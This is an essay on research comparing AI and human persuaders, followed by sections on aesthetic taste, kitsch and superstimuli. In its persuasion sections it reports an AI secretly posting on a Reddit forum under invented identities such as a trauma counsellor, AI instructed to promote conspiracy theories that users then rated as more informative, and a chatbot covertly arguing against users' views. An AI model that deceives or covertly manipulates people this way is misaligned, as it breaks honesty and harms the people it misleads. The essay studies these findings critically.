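Researchers measure persuasion by asking people for their view on an issue before and after the persuader talks to them. The score is the change in their view, unlike a poem's score, which is its readers' judgment of it. Researchers may also ask people what they thought of the persuader, but those answers don't count towards the score.

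An audience can find one debater more informative and still move towards the other's position. In 2019 Project Debater, a system that IBM built for debating, argued for subsidised preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Of the audience, 58% thought Project Debater had enriched their knowledge and 20% thought Natarajan had. Yet support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62%, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%.

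GPT-4o, a later model, ranked higher at changing minds than at impressing judges. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of the model that used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Contractors rated its written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. When researchers from Zurich secretly let it post on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The two results aren't directly comparable, because on the forum the AI also invented identities, including a trauma counsellor. Users who found out would presumably take back their approval, and whether the forum result shows that AI is more persuasive depends on what counts as manipulation.

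### A contest with well-paid experts

Until 2026 there was little evidence on how AI compared with skilled persuaders. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) said that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. In March, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

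When a chatbot persuades people better than an advertisement does, part of its advantage may come from the conversational format, because an advertisement can't respond to what the viewer thinks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had human experts and AI try to persuade people in the same kind of conversation. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were chatting with a person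 or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and a persuader's score is roughly how much more its listeners' ratings moved than the control group's.

The human persuaders came from four groups:

| Human group | Experience and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Recruited online, with no selection for skill | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Got through a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
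| Elite debaters | 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who saw the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

The experts had good reasons to try hard. They could win bonuses of £1,000, and the researchers also paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

In the first two experiments, AI moved listeners by an average of 13.9 points. A listener who started at 40, mildly against a policy, would typically end at about 54 after talking to the AI and about 49 after talking to an elite debater. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, only about a point more than the lay people. The canvassers' experience may not have helped much in an unfamiliar medium, as with the crisis-line volunteers who wrote comforting notes.

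### Did any one person beat the AI?

AI could beat the average debater and still lose to the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for individual humans who were credibly more persuasive than AI and found none. This comes closer to testing AI against the best humans than anything in the research on poetry or fiction.

The results for individual debaters are noisy, however. The 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. If listeners' changes of opinion typically vary by 20 points, an average over 18 conversations will usually be off by almost 5 points. The study could easily have missed a debater who was a point or two better than the AI.

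The spread of skill among the debaters is better evidence that none of them could match the AI. The researchers modeled the debaters' skill and found no differences beyond what chance would produce. To be cautious, they instead used the spread across all the human groups, a standard deviation of 0.7 points. At that spread, a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations better than the average debater to match the AI. The true spread could be larger, but it would have to be several times larger before even the best of the 56 debaters was likely to match the AI.

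Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might persuade better than debaters and canvassers. Linch's examples of peak human persuasion include Bill Clinton discussing politics in person, which nobody has tested against AI.

### What made the AI more persuasive?

In the second experiment, elite debaters got a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. After coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

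When the AI was limited to about the same message length and speed as the coached debaters, it was only as persuasive as they were. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and arrived after 95 seconds. The restricted version sent 55 words after 92 seconds and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

Shorter messages contain fewer facts. The researchers used software to identify every checkable factual claim and search the web for evidence. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness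 between AI and people.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and 13 group averages is a small sample. Persuaders who make more claims usually make a larger number of accurate claims too, so the difference between 89% and 75% is weak evidence on its own that accuracy doesn't matter. That evidence is stronger because accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. The slowdown was an experiment, but it changed the length, delay and number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

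Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making more claims could persuade people. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves. A listener gains something from an argument she had never considered but not from being impressed by a list's length, and we can't tell from the data which happened.

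Other plausible explanations for the AI's lead fit the data less well. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones, and the AI led them by 6.0 points. The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so sounding more certain doesn't explain its lead.

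Tailoring a message to the listener doesn't seem to matter much in persuasion, though it ought to help a maker whose judges have different tastes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes an earlier study of more than 42,000 people in which models were more persuasive when they used many facts. Fitting the message to a listener's attitudes and demographics did little.

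### Listeners could not tell what was true

Listeners in these experiments mostly couldn't spot inaccurate claims, which matters if claims persuade whether or not they are accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims, like accurate ones, made people feel they had learned a lot. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

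People can think better of an AI that misleads them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and it could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against it. When the researchers later corrected the false information, the increase in belief disappeared. Neither people's approval of the AI nor their initial change in belief was a good guide to what they would think with better information.

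Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but accuracy hardly mattered in debates about UK policy. This is probably because there are plenty of true things to say for either side of a spending decision, but few in support of a false conspiracy theory.

### Is it fair to win on speed?

The unrestricted result is the right one for judging who changes more minds in 15 minutes of typed conversation, because a campaign choosing between a debater and an AI has no reason to slow the AI down. We count a chess engine's wins in full even though it examines far more positions than any person could.

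The slowed version is a better test of whether AI finds better things to say. At equal length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as coached elite debaters. That is a very high standard for a general-purpose chatbot to meet, but the AI's lead without those limits seems to come from saying more.

Even this comparison was not quite equal. The researchers limited how quickly the AI's messages arrived, but the AI could still compose them almost instantly, while a debater had to read, think and type in the same minute and a half. On the other hand, the AI was instructed to persuade by giving information, which suits long messages, and another strategy might have worked better in 55 words.

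The software also slowed the humans. It blocked pasting to keep AI-written text out of their messages, and it stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. An experienced campaigner would normally have prepared paragraphs ready. Letting the debaters paste from notes they had written themselves would show how much of the gap comes from typing.

The advantage of making more claims probably has a limit. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, and 37 claims in 14 minutes is already one every 23 seconds. If each tripling adds the same amount, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims, or about one every 8 seconds. Few people could read that quickly, let alone consider each claim.

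### Asking for money

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, which, unlike changing a survey answer, costs them something. In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

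Listeners also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings were consistent with the measured persuasive effect, although the researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more favourably.

Linch thinks the headline claim that AI is several times as effective as professional fundraisers overstates the result, because the donations were fractions of a pound. AppcoUK's own record supports this objection. It raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Giving up part of a bonus received minutes earlier is much easier than giving £36.50 of one's own money. The AI also had instructions to explain what donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. The result shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but not that it would raise three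 times as much for a charity.

### Ten months later

Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated the same positions, between five and ten months after their conversations. These are the average effects in the conversations they followed up:

| | Straight afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
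| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The AI's remaining effect was small but detectable, and the humans' was not detectable. About four and a half months after the experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 and could no longer detect any influence from the AI or the canvassers on how much of it went to the charity.

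Much of the decline may happen early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, compared with about 14% for AI in the longer follow-up. The two studies used different models, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how quickly the effect fades.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants saying what researchers wanted to hear. This seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted, but less convincing for the 11 points that faded, which could include both politeness and real but temporary changes of mind. A persuader whose client needs a vote next week may not care whether the effect lasts, but a listener's opinion ten months later is arguably a better guide to what she really thinks.

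### When an audience decides the winner

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate and picked a winner. They chose the AI 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie with only about 500 verdicts. The AI ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average performance score, but the exact order doesn't mean much because each human took part in only about five debates.

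The AI scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. Raters' own opinions also tended to shift towards the side they picked as the winner. It is not obvious whether the shift or the verdict came first, since people may pick whichever side they have come to agree with.

The newer models' lead in the Hackenburg experiments may simply reflect two years of progress. But the difference in format probably matters too, because a debater can tell the audience that the other side's statistic is wrong, while a listener chatting alone with an AI has to notice the error herself. If the AI persuades by making more claims than anyone can check, a competent opponent should reduce its advantage. Nobody has yet tested this by entering current models in the same kind of debate and measuring how much the audience's views change.

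### Getting people to listen

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

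Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

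The experiment shows that a maker can be very good at persuading an attentive listener and still have almost no influence on an inattentive one. It doesn't show that covert arguments are weak, because the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely discuss economic policy with it. Nor does it compare AI with people, who would also struggle to change someone's politics while helping with her emails.

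*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The contests with debaters and canvassers measured only acceptance. Simon reports the group's estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, even though each AI conversation costs almost nothing, because reaching people is still expensive.

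Results from the 2026 US midterm elections suggest that the first step, getting voters to reply, is difficult. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that used chatbots to text voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them. If every voter who replied moved by 13.9 points, as listeners did in the experiments, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would be about a quarter of a point.

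Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons. But he is right that volunteering for a long discussion makes people unusually easy to persuade. Professional canvassers also have to get people to listen in the first place, and the experiments did not test that skill.

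Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although AI labels lower the ratings of pictures and comforting replies. A label may change what people think of the maker without changing how much the message persuades them. A campaign could persuade voters with AI messages and still annoy them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments measure changes in attitude, not whether people consider AI outreach legitimate.

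### Would AI win by phone or in person?

The typed format particularly favors AI. The human debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including reading and thinking time, but people speak at around 150. The AI's average message would take about two minutes to say aloud. On the phone, the human could say far more and the AI would have to say less. If the number of claims explains most of the AI's lead, a spoken contest should be much closer.

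*The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which AI voices held live phone conversations with 4,300 people and tried to change their political views. The purpose was to compare male-sounding and female-sounding voices, which were about equally persuasive overall (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). Because the experiment compared AI voices only with each other, it doesn't show whether a human caller would have done better.

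Human persuaders might also benefit from meeting listeners in person, where they could build rapport or carry more authority. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but cite two reasons to doubt that the benefit would be large. Video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging, and attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

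Trust between people who know each other may be harder for AI to match. Much real persuasion comes from friends, relatives and doctors, and a friend with one good reason and a record of being right might well be more persuasive than a stranger making 37 claims. The experiments didn't test this, because all the persuaders were strangers to their listeners.

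## When casual and expert judges disagree, whose taste is the standard?

When people compare pieces of fiction, the winner can depend on who is judging. AI imitations of famous authors, written from instructions alone, won on quality with general readers but lost badly with MFA-trained ones. Anyone who says the AI wrote better has to say which readers count, or show that one group judges better than the other. Persuasion contests avoid this problem because each listener is the authority on whether she was persuaded.

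Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, examined what each group responds to. They pooled five datasets with 1,471 short narratives and 101 readers, measured 17 features of each text, and fitted a separate statistical model to each reader's preferences. Software then sorted the readers by which features mattered most to them, producing one mostly lay group and one mostly expert group. Lay readers gave more weight to elaborate sentences and a varied vocabulary, provided the text was still easy to read. Experts gave more weight to sentence rhythm, range of themes and changes of emotional tone, and the stories they liked were less cheerful.

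The two groups read different texts, which may explain some of the disagreement. In one dataset, business students compared a small model's film synopses with ordinary people's and preferred the AI's 58% of the time. In another, experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker* and preferred the AI's only 2% of the time. Most readers would probably have preferred the AI's writing less often when comparing it with *The New Yorker*'s. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence of a real difference in taste, because both groups judged the same pairs.

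### Why easy work pleases

Psychologists use the word fluency for how easy something feels to see, read or understand. According to the fluency account, people like things more when they are easy to process. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) reviews the evidence. People tend to prefer symmetrical designs, typical faces and pictures they have seen before, all of which are easier to take in. They like names that are easy to pronounce, and buy more of the brands and shares with such names. Pictures that are easy to process also produce more activity in the muscles people use to smile.

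This fits the experiment with GPT-3.5's poems, in which readers explained their guesses about who wrote each poem. They said that a human poem didn't make sense, or something similar, 144 times, compared with 29 times for AI poems, according to the newsletter Read Max.

Taken alone, though, the account wrongly predicts that experts like clichés more than anyone else does. Someone who has read thousands of novels has met every stock phrase many times, so she should find clichés especially easy to read. Yoo and colleagues helpfully revise the theory, arguing that people also have expectations about ease itself, and that ease may please more when it comes as a surprise. The ease of a cliché won't surprise an expert, so it may please her less.

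What a judge likes also depends on their goals. In one experiment that Yoo and colleagues describe, people liked androgynous faces when they only had to spot a face, but disliked the same faces when they had to sort them into male and female. Similarly, a reader who wants to relax may dislike an ambiguous story that would please someone looking for a puzzle.

Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, point out that people can like a work because it is pleasant or because it is interesting. Most studies ask only how much people like something, and their results conflict on whether people like things more when they are easy to take in. A reader asked which of two excerpts is better written could be judging by either kind of liking.

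### What counts as kitsch

Critics have a harsher word for work that pleases by being easy. Painters and dealers in Munich began using "kitsch" around 1870 for cheap artistic stuff, and people now apply it to garden gnomes, pulp fiction and sentimental songs. The philosopher Tomáš Kulka set three conditions for it in *Kitsch and Art* (1996):

- the subject is charged with stock emotions, so people respond to it without reflecting;
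- people can identify the subject instantly and without effort;
- the work does not substantially enrich what people associate with the subject.

*A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art* (Ortlieb and Carbon, 2019) illustrates these conditions with pictures of couples. A cute picture of two small children sharing a first kiss meets all three. Picasso's *The Kiss* from 1928 fails the second because the couple look like a pile of stone slabs. René Magritte's *The Lovers* is realistic and easy to identify, but both faces are veiled, and a viewer who wonders why goes beyond the stock response. The third condition also depends on the viewer, since a garden gnome may be a revelation to a child who has never seen one.

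### Kitschier and more enjoyable

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, tested whether AI stories are kitsch. They took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a competition for very short fiction. GPT-4o reduced each one to a premise and then, without seeing the original, wrote a new story of the same length from that premise. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from said which one in each pair was kitschier.

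In a pilot with 60 people, the votes split almost evenly because people meant different things by the word. In the main study, the researchers first asked 101 readers to choose one of four definitions.

| What the reader took kitsch to mean | Readers | Judged the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
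| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, ironic or for a particular taste | 27 | 42.2% |

Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons, and this figure varied little between the four groups.

The top two definitions match Kulka's conditions, and about half the readers chose one of them. The published percentages imply that in roughly 55% of these readers' comparisons, the reader found the AI story both kitschier and more enjoyable. So people can notice that a story is sentimental or undemanding and still prefer it. Readers who took kitsch to mean bad art judged the human story kitschier about two thirds of the time, even though a competition jury had given the human stories prizes.

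The method may have made the AI's stories more sentimental. In one of the human originals, a man drinks on a park bench, and the reader has to piece together what happened to a girl called Bella. GPT-4o's premise for it was about a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", which was likely to produce stock emotion. Its version ends with the father resolving to honour the dead girl's memory. Giving the same premises to human writers would have made a fairer comparison, though GPT-4o wrote the premise itself, so the sentimentality still came from GPT-4o.

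### Is kitsch unavoidable?

Klinge and colleagues argue more strongly that the way developers train these models almost necessarily produces kitsch. A model learns to predict likely next words, which favours conventional phrasing and common subjects. Developers then train it on human ratings, which rewards mass appeal. The researchers also argue that a model has no inner life and therefore nothing of its own to communicate.

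The argument from likely words is weakened by the fact that which words are likely depends on what the model was trained on. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the same model used in the kitsch study, on a single author's writing. The model was still trained to predict words, but the likely words were now that author's, and MFA-trained readers narrowly preferred the resulting excerpts to human ones. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained any measurable part of the link between AI-sounding prose and those readers' choices.

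This only partly refutes the claim. Nobody asked those readers about kitsch, and the models worked from a detailed account of what should happen in each excerpt, so they didn't have to think of a subject. Klinge and colleagues also describe kitsch as borrowing styles that other artists invented, which is what an imitation of a famous novelist does. But the result shows that with some extra training, even a model from 2024 could avoid at least clichéd prose. The kitsch study tested no other model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

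The argument from inner life is harder to test. If a work is kitsch whenever its maker had nothing to communicate, and AI never has anything to communicate, then AI work is kitsch by definition, however readers react to it. Kulka's third condition is more useful, because readers can report whether a story changed how they think about its subject.

### Phrases that impress once

In the essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger Nostalgebraist found a related fault in stories by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. R1 crammed its stories with what Nostalgebraist, borrowing a term from Allen Ginsberg, called "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress the reader immediately. Many join something abstract to something physical. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026) gives examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model, including a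 jar of laughter that shatters and pools on the floorboards.

Any one of these phrases might be rather good. But Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, saw the same devices in story after story, from several models. They said a reader can recognise R1's style on sight after about ten of its stories.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks bad taste is the overuse of tricks that are easy even for a poor artist and delight untrained audiences, but annoy people who have seen them too often. His main example is art for small children, with its rainbows, sparkles and smiling animals. He suspects that R1 learned its tricks because untrained raters rewarded them and because a fairly small model couldn't manage anything subtler.

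That explanation is partly a guess about how R1 was trained, but people also write this way when graders reward it. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer who earned marks at school for essays with grand openings and impressive vocabulary, and who argues that ChatGPT writes like people with that schooling.

If Alexander is right, a phrase is bad only for readers who have seen it too often, so a newcomer who enjoys it is less clearly mistaken.

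Alexander imagines a superintelligence that finds even our most sophisticated art crude. It values only something that looks to us like a featureless sphere, with variations in texture too fine for us to perceive. We presumably wouldn't give up human art for such spheres, so he asks why ordinary people should give up what they like because a human expert is tired of it.

### Hume's true judges and Mill's test

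Hume would have sided with the expert. He wrote in 1757 that some beauty is "florid and superficial", pleases at first and soon palls, and he took this as a reason to trust practised judges over new ones. He also held that beauty is a feeling rather than a property of objects. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* explains, he did not conclude that everyone's feelings are equally good. His true judges have five qualities:

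- good sense, to follow how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose;
- delicacy, to notice small merits and faults;
- practice in the art;
- comparison, meaning wide acquaintance with other works;
- freedom from prejudice.

For Hume, the joint verdict of such people is the standard of taste.

Most of the blind tests used judges who would not meet Hume's criteria. Hume thought a first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" and that nobody should judge an important work without rereading it. People who rarely read poetry and rated each poem once lack both the practice and the experience of comparing works that he required. MFA-trained readers come closer, although any who marked prose down merely because it sounded like a chatbot would fail his requirement that a judge be free of prejudice.

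John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861), though for pleasures rather than works of art. If nearly everyone who knows two pleasures well prefers one, and not because they feel they ought to, Mill considered that one more desirable. Applied to fiction, this test favours the experts, because most people who read difficult novels know both kinds, while many people have read only easy ones.

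Neither test guarantees that humans win. The MFA-trained readers are probably the closest in these experiments to the judges Hume and Mill had in mind. They preferred the fine-tuned models' writing, but they were far from the near-unanimity Mill wanted.

### Why trust these judges?

An old objection is that Hume argues in a circle, defining good works as the ones good judges like and good judges as the ones who like good works. Hume replied that whether someone has the five qualities is a question of fact. He was partly right, since we can count how many poems someone has read without deciding which of them are good.

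We can also test whether a judge detects differences. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste* describes an ideal restaurant critic who eats blindfolded and gets each dish several times without knowing it. If her ratings of the same dish agree no better than her ratings of different dishes, nobody should listen to her. Researchers could test judges of poetry the same way. But, as with the leather in Hume's wine story, detecting a difference doesn't show that it makes the dish better or worse. Good sense and prejudice are harder still to assess without some prior view of what deserves a judge's attention.

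A different problem with Mill's test is that experience changes people as well as informing them. Ten years of studying wine might make someone enjoy cheap wine less, in which case her preference for expensive wine doesn't show that casual drinkers are missing much. Also, people who take MFAs presumably liked demanding fiction before they started. It would be more informative to assign casual readers at random to a year of demanding fiction and then ask what they prefer. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of any change in their answers came from seeing more in the fiction and how much from learning what to say about it.

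Alexander doubts that experts get more pleasure from art than other people do. He notes that they spend most of their time criticising one another's art, and says his small daughter gets more joy from the song "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything. Mill would answer that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. But his only evidence that a pleasure is of higher quality is that experienced judges prefer it, so his answer won't persuade anyone who already distrusts those judges.

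Expert taste may also partly reflect class. Ortlieb and Carbon cite the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who saw in Western aesthetics "a fundamental refusal of the *facile*", meaning contempt for whatever is easy to understand. If enjoying difficult art takes an education, then sneering at easy art is a way to show that one has had it. Hume gives reason to suspect this when he writes that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration.

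Blind testing removes some of the snobbery, because judges can't defer to a famous name. Some remains, because a difficult style also signals prestige. But a snobbish critic may still be right that a story's ending is trite.

Even if experts see more in a work, a casual reader could still ask why she should care. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this "the real problem" with Hume's standard in a 2002 article. His answer, roughly, is that good judges can lead us to works that would reward us more than the ones we already enjoy. This seems right for people who are willing to read up on the background. *Animal Farm* means more to someone who knows the history of Soviet communism, and the basics don't take long to learn. The answer is less convincing for someone who hears one poem a year, at a funeral, and needs it to work on first hearing.

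### Naming the standard

Pluralists hold that there are several standards of taste and that none is right for every purpose. Marco and colleagues lean this way, concluding that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Even Hume accepted some blameless disagreement. He thought a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody could say which preference was correct.

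The same person may also want different things at different times. Ortlieb and Carbon propose that people are drawn to kitsch when they feel vulnerable and to challenging art when they feel secure. They cite preliminary evidence that decorative objects seemed less kitschy to people who had just imagined threats to their existence.

Even under pluralism, some verdicts are better than others. A reader misjudges a story by her own standard if she skims it and misses the point, but not if she understands it and wants a more comforting one. Many of the readers in the kitsch study had noticed what critics complain about and enjoyed the AI story more anyway. Some of them might still tire of such stories after reading a hundred.

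Pluralism is risky because it lets people choose the standard after they see the result. An AI enthusiast can cite the general readers and a sceptic can cite the critics, both accurately. Researchers can prevent this by naming the judges before the test and reporting each group's results separately.

Some claims hold whichever group sets the standard. For example, both general and MFA-trained readers preferred the fine-tuned models' imitations.

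## Does optimising for approval produce superstimuli?

Even when every group of judges approves of a piece of work, it may not be good. A sceptic might suspect that AI systems trained on human ratings win approval the way junk food does, by exaggerating a few features that people can't help responding to. In biology, a superstimulus is an artificial object that exaggerates such features and so triggers a stronger response than the natural things for which the response evolved or was learned.

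### The red rod

In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied how herring gull chicks beg for food. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up a meal. Tinbergen's team showed chicks a series of model heads, changing the features slightly each time. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which hardly looked like a gull. Adult birds make similar mistakes. An oystercatcher, for example, will try to sit on an artificial egg much larger than its own.

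The usual explanation is that a response only has to work on the things an animal encounters. In a gull's nest, anything long, red and high in contrast is almost always a parent's bill, so a chick that pecks harder at redder and sharper things gets fed. No parent has a bill like the rod, so natural selection never weeded out chicks that would prefer one, and nothing limits the preference beyond the range of real bills.

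Biologists still disagree about why the chicks like this rod. Tinbergen thought that chicks first see the bill from below, which makes the red spot look longer. Ross-Smith tested this in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009) and found little support for it. She found some evidence that the chicks prefer food that is red, thin or striped, but she couldn't rule out that the preference is an accident of their nervous systems. She also found that chicks quickly adjust their pecking with experience, which is a reason for caution in applying the idea to human readers, who have far more experience than hatchlings.

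Exaggeration can also backfire. Cuckoo chicks are a textbook example of a natural superstimulus because their loud begging gets other birds to feed them. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played cuckoo begging calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely exploit, the parents did not bring more food, and the males brought less.

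The effect of exaggerating a stimulus seems to depend on what is exaggerated. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans. When a stimulus is made more intense, animals often respond to it considerably more strongly than to familiar ones. When a change only rearranges the same amount of stimulation, as a change of colour does, the strongest response is to something close to the familiar stimulus, and it isn't much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. If the same holds for taste, an AI might gain a lot of approval by adding praise, length or bright colour, but a great poem isn't simply a more intense version of a good one. The review covers responses to things like light and sound, so applying it to taste is an analogy.

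### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer an exaggeration, an effect called peak shift. If an experimenter rewards a pigeon for pecking at a green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres and punishes it for pecking at a slightly yellower one of 560, the pigeon will often respond most to a light below 550, which it was never rewarded for pecking.

*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* gives the standard explanation. Reward creates a tendency to peck that follows a bell curve centred on 550 nanometres. Punishment creates a similar curve of reluctance centred on 560. The pigeon's response is the first curve minus the second. If the first has a height of 1, the second has a height of 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 15 nanometres, the response is 0.60 at 550 but 0.64 at 545, because moving away from the punished light reduces the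 reluctance faster than the tendency to peck. At 530 the response is down to 0.34.

So peak shift in this example is a small, limited overshoot. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports an even weaker effect in one experiment with bumblebees, which visited the shifted colour about as often as the rewarded one. Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and the gull chicks' preference, even though the pigeon learns its preference and the chick hatches with it.

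### Is art already a superstimulus?

If human artists already use superstimuli, it would be odd to object to AI using them. In *The Science of Art* (1999), the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein argue that artists do. They start with caricature. To draw Richard Nixon, a cartoonist in effect subtracts the average face from Nixon's and amplifies the difference, so the drawing looks more like Nixon than Nixon does. They think Indian sculptors did the same with the female figure, and that Van Gogh may have done it with the colours of sunflowers. They write that "All art is caricature", but immediately add that this isn't literally true.

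They also imagine an art gallery for gulls, where Tinbergen's rod, which they misdescribe as a brown stick with red stripes, would be displayed like a Picasso. Ramachandran later wrote that modern artists had found, by trial and error, the human equivalent of the chick's striped stick.

There is some evidence that optimising for approval produces mild superstimuli. Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 painted portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and similar age, and the painted faces had larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips. Painters evidently exaggerate features that people find attractive. But flattering portraits also please the sitter, who is often paying, and larger eyes don't make a portrait a better work of art.

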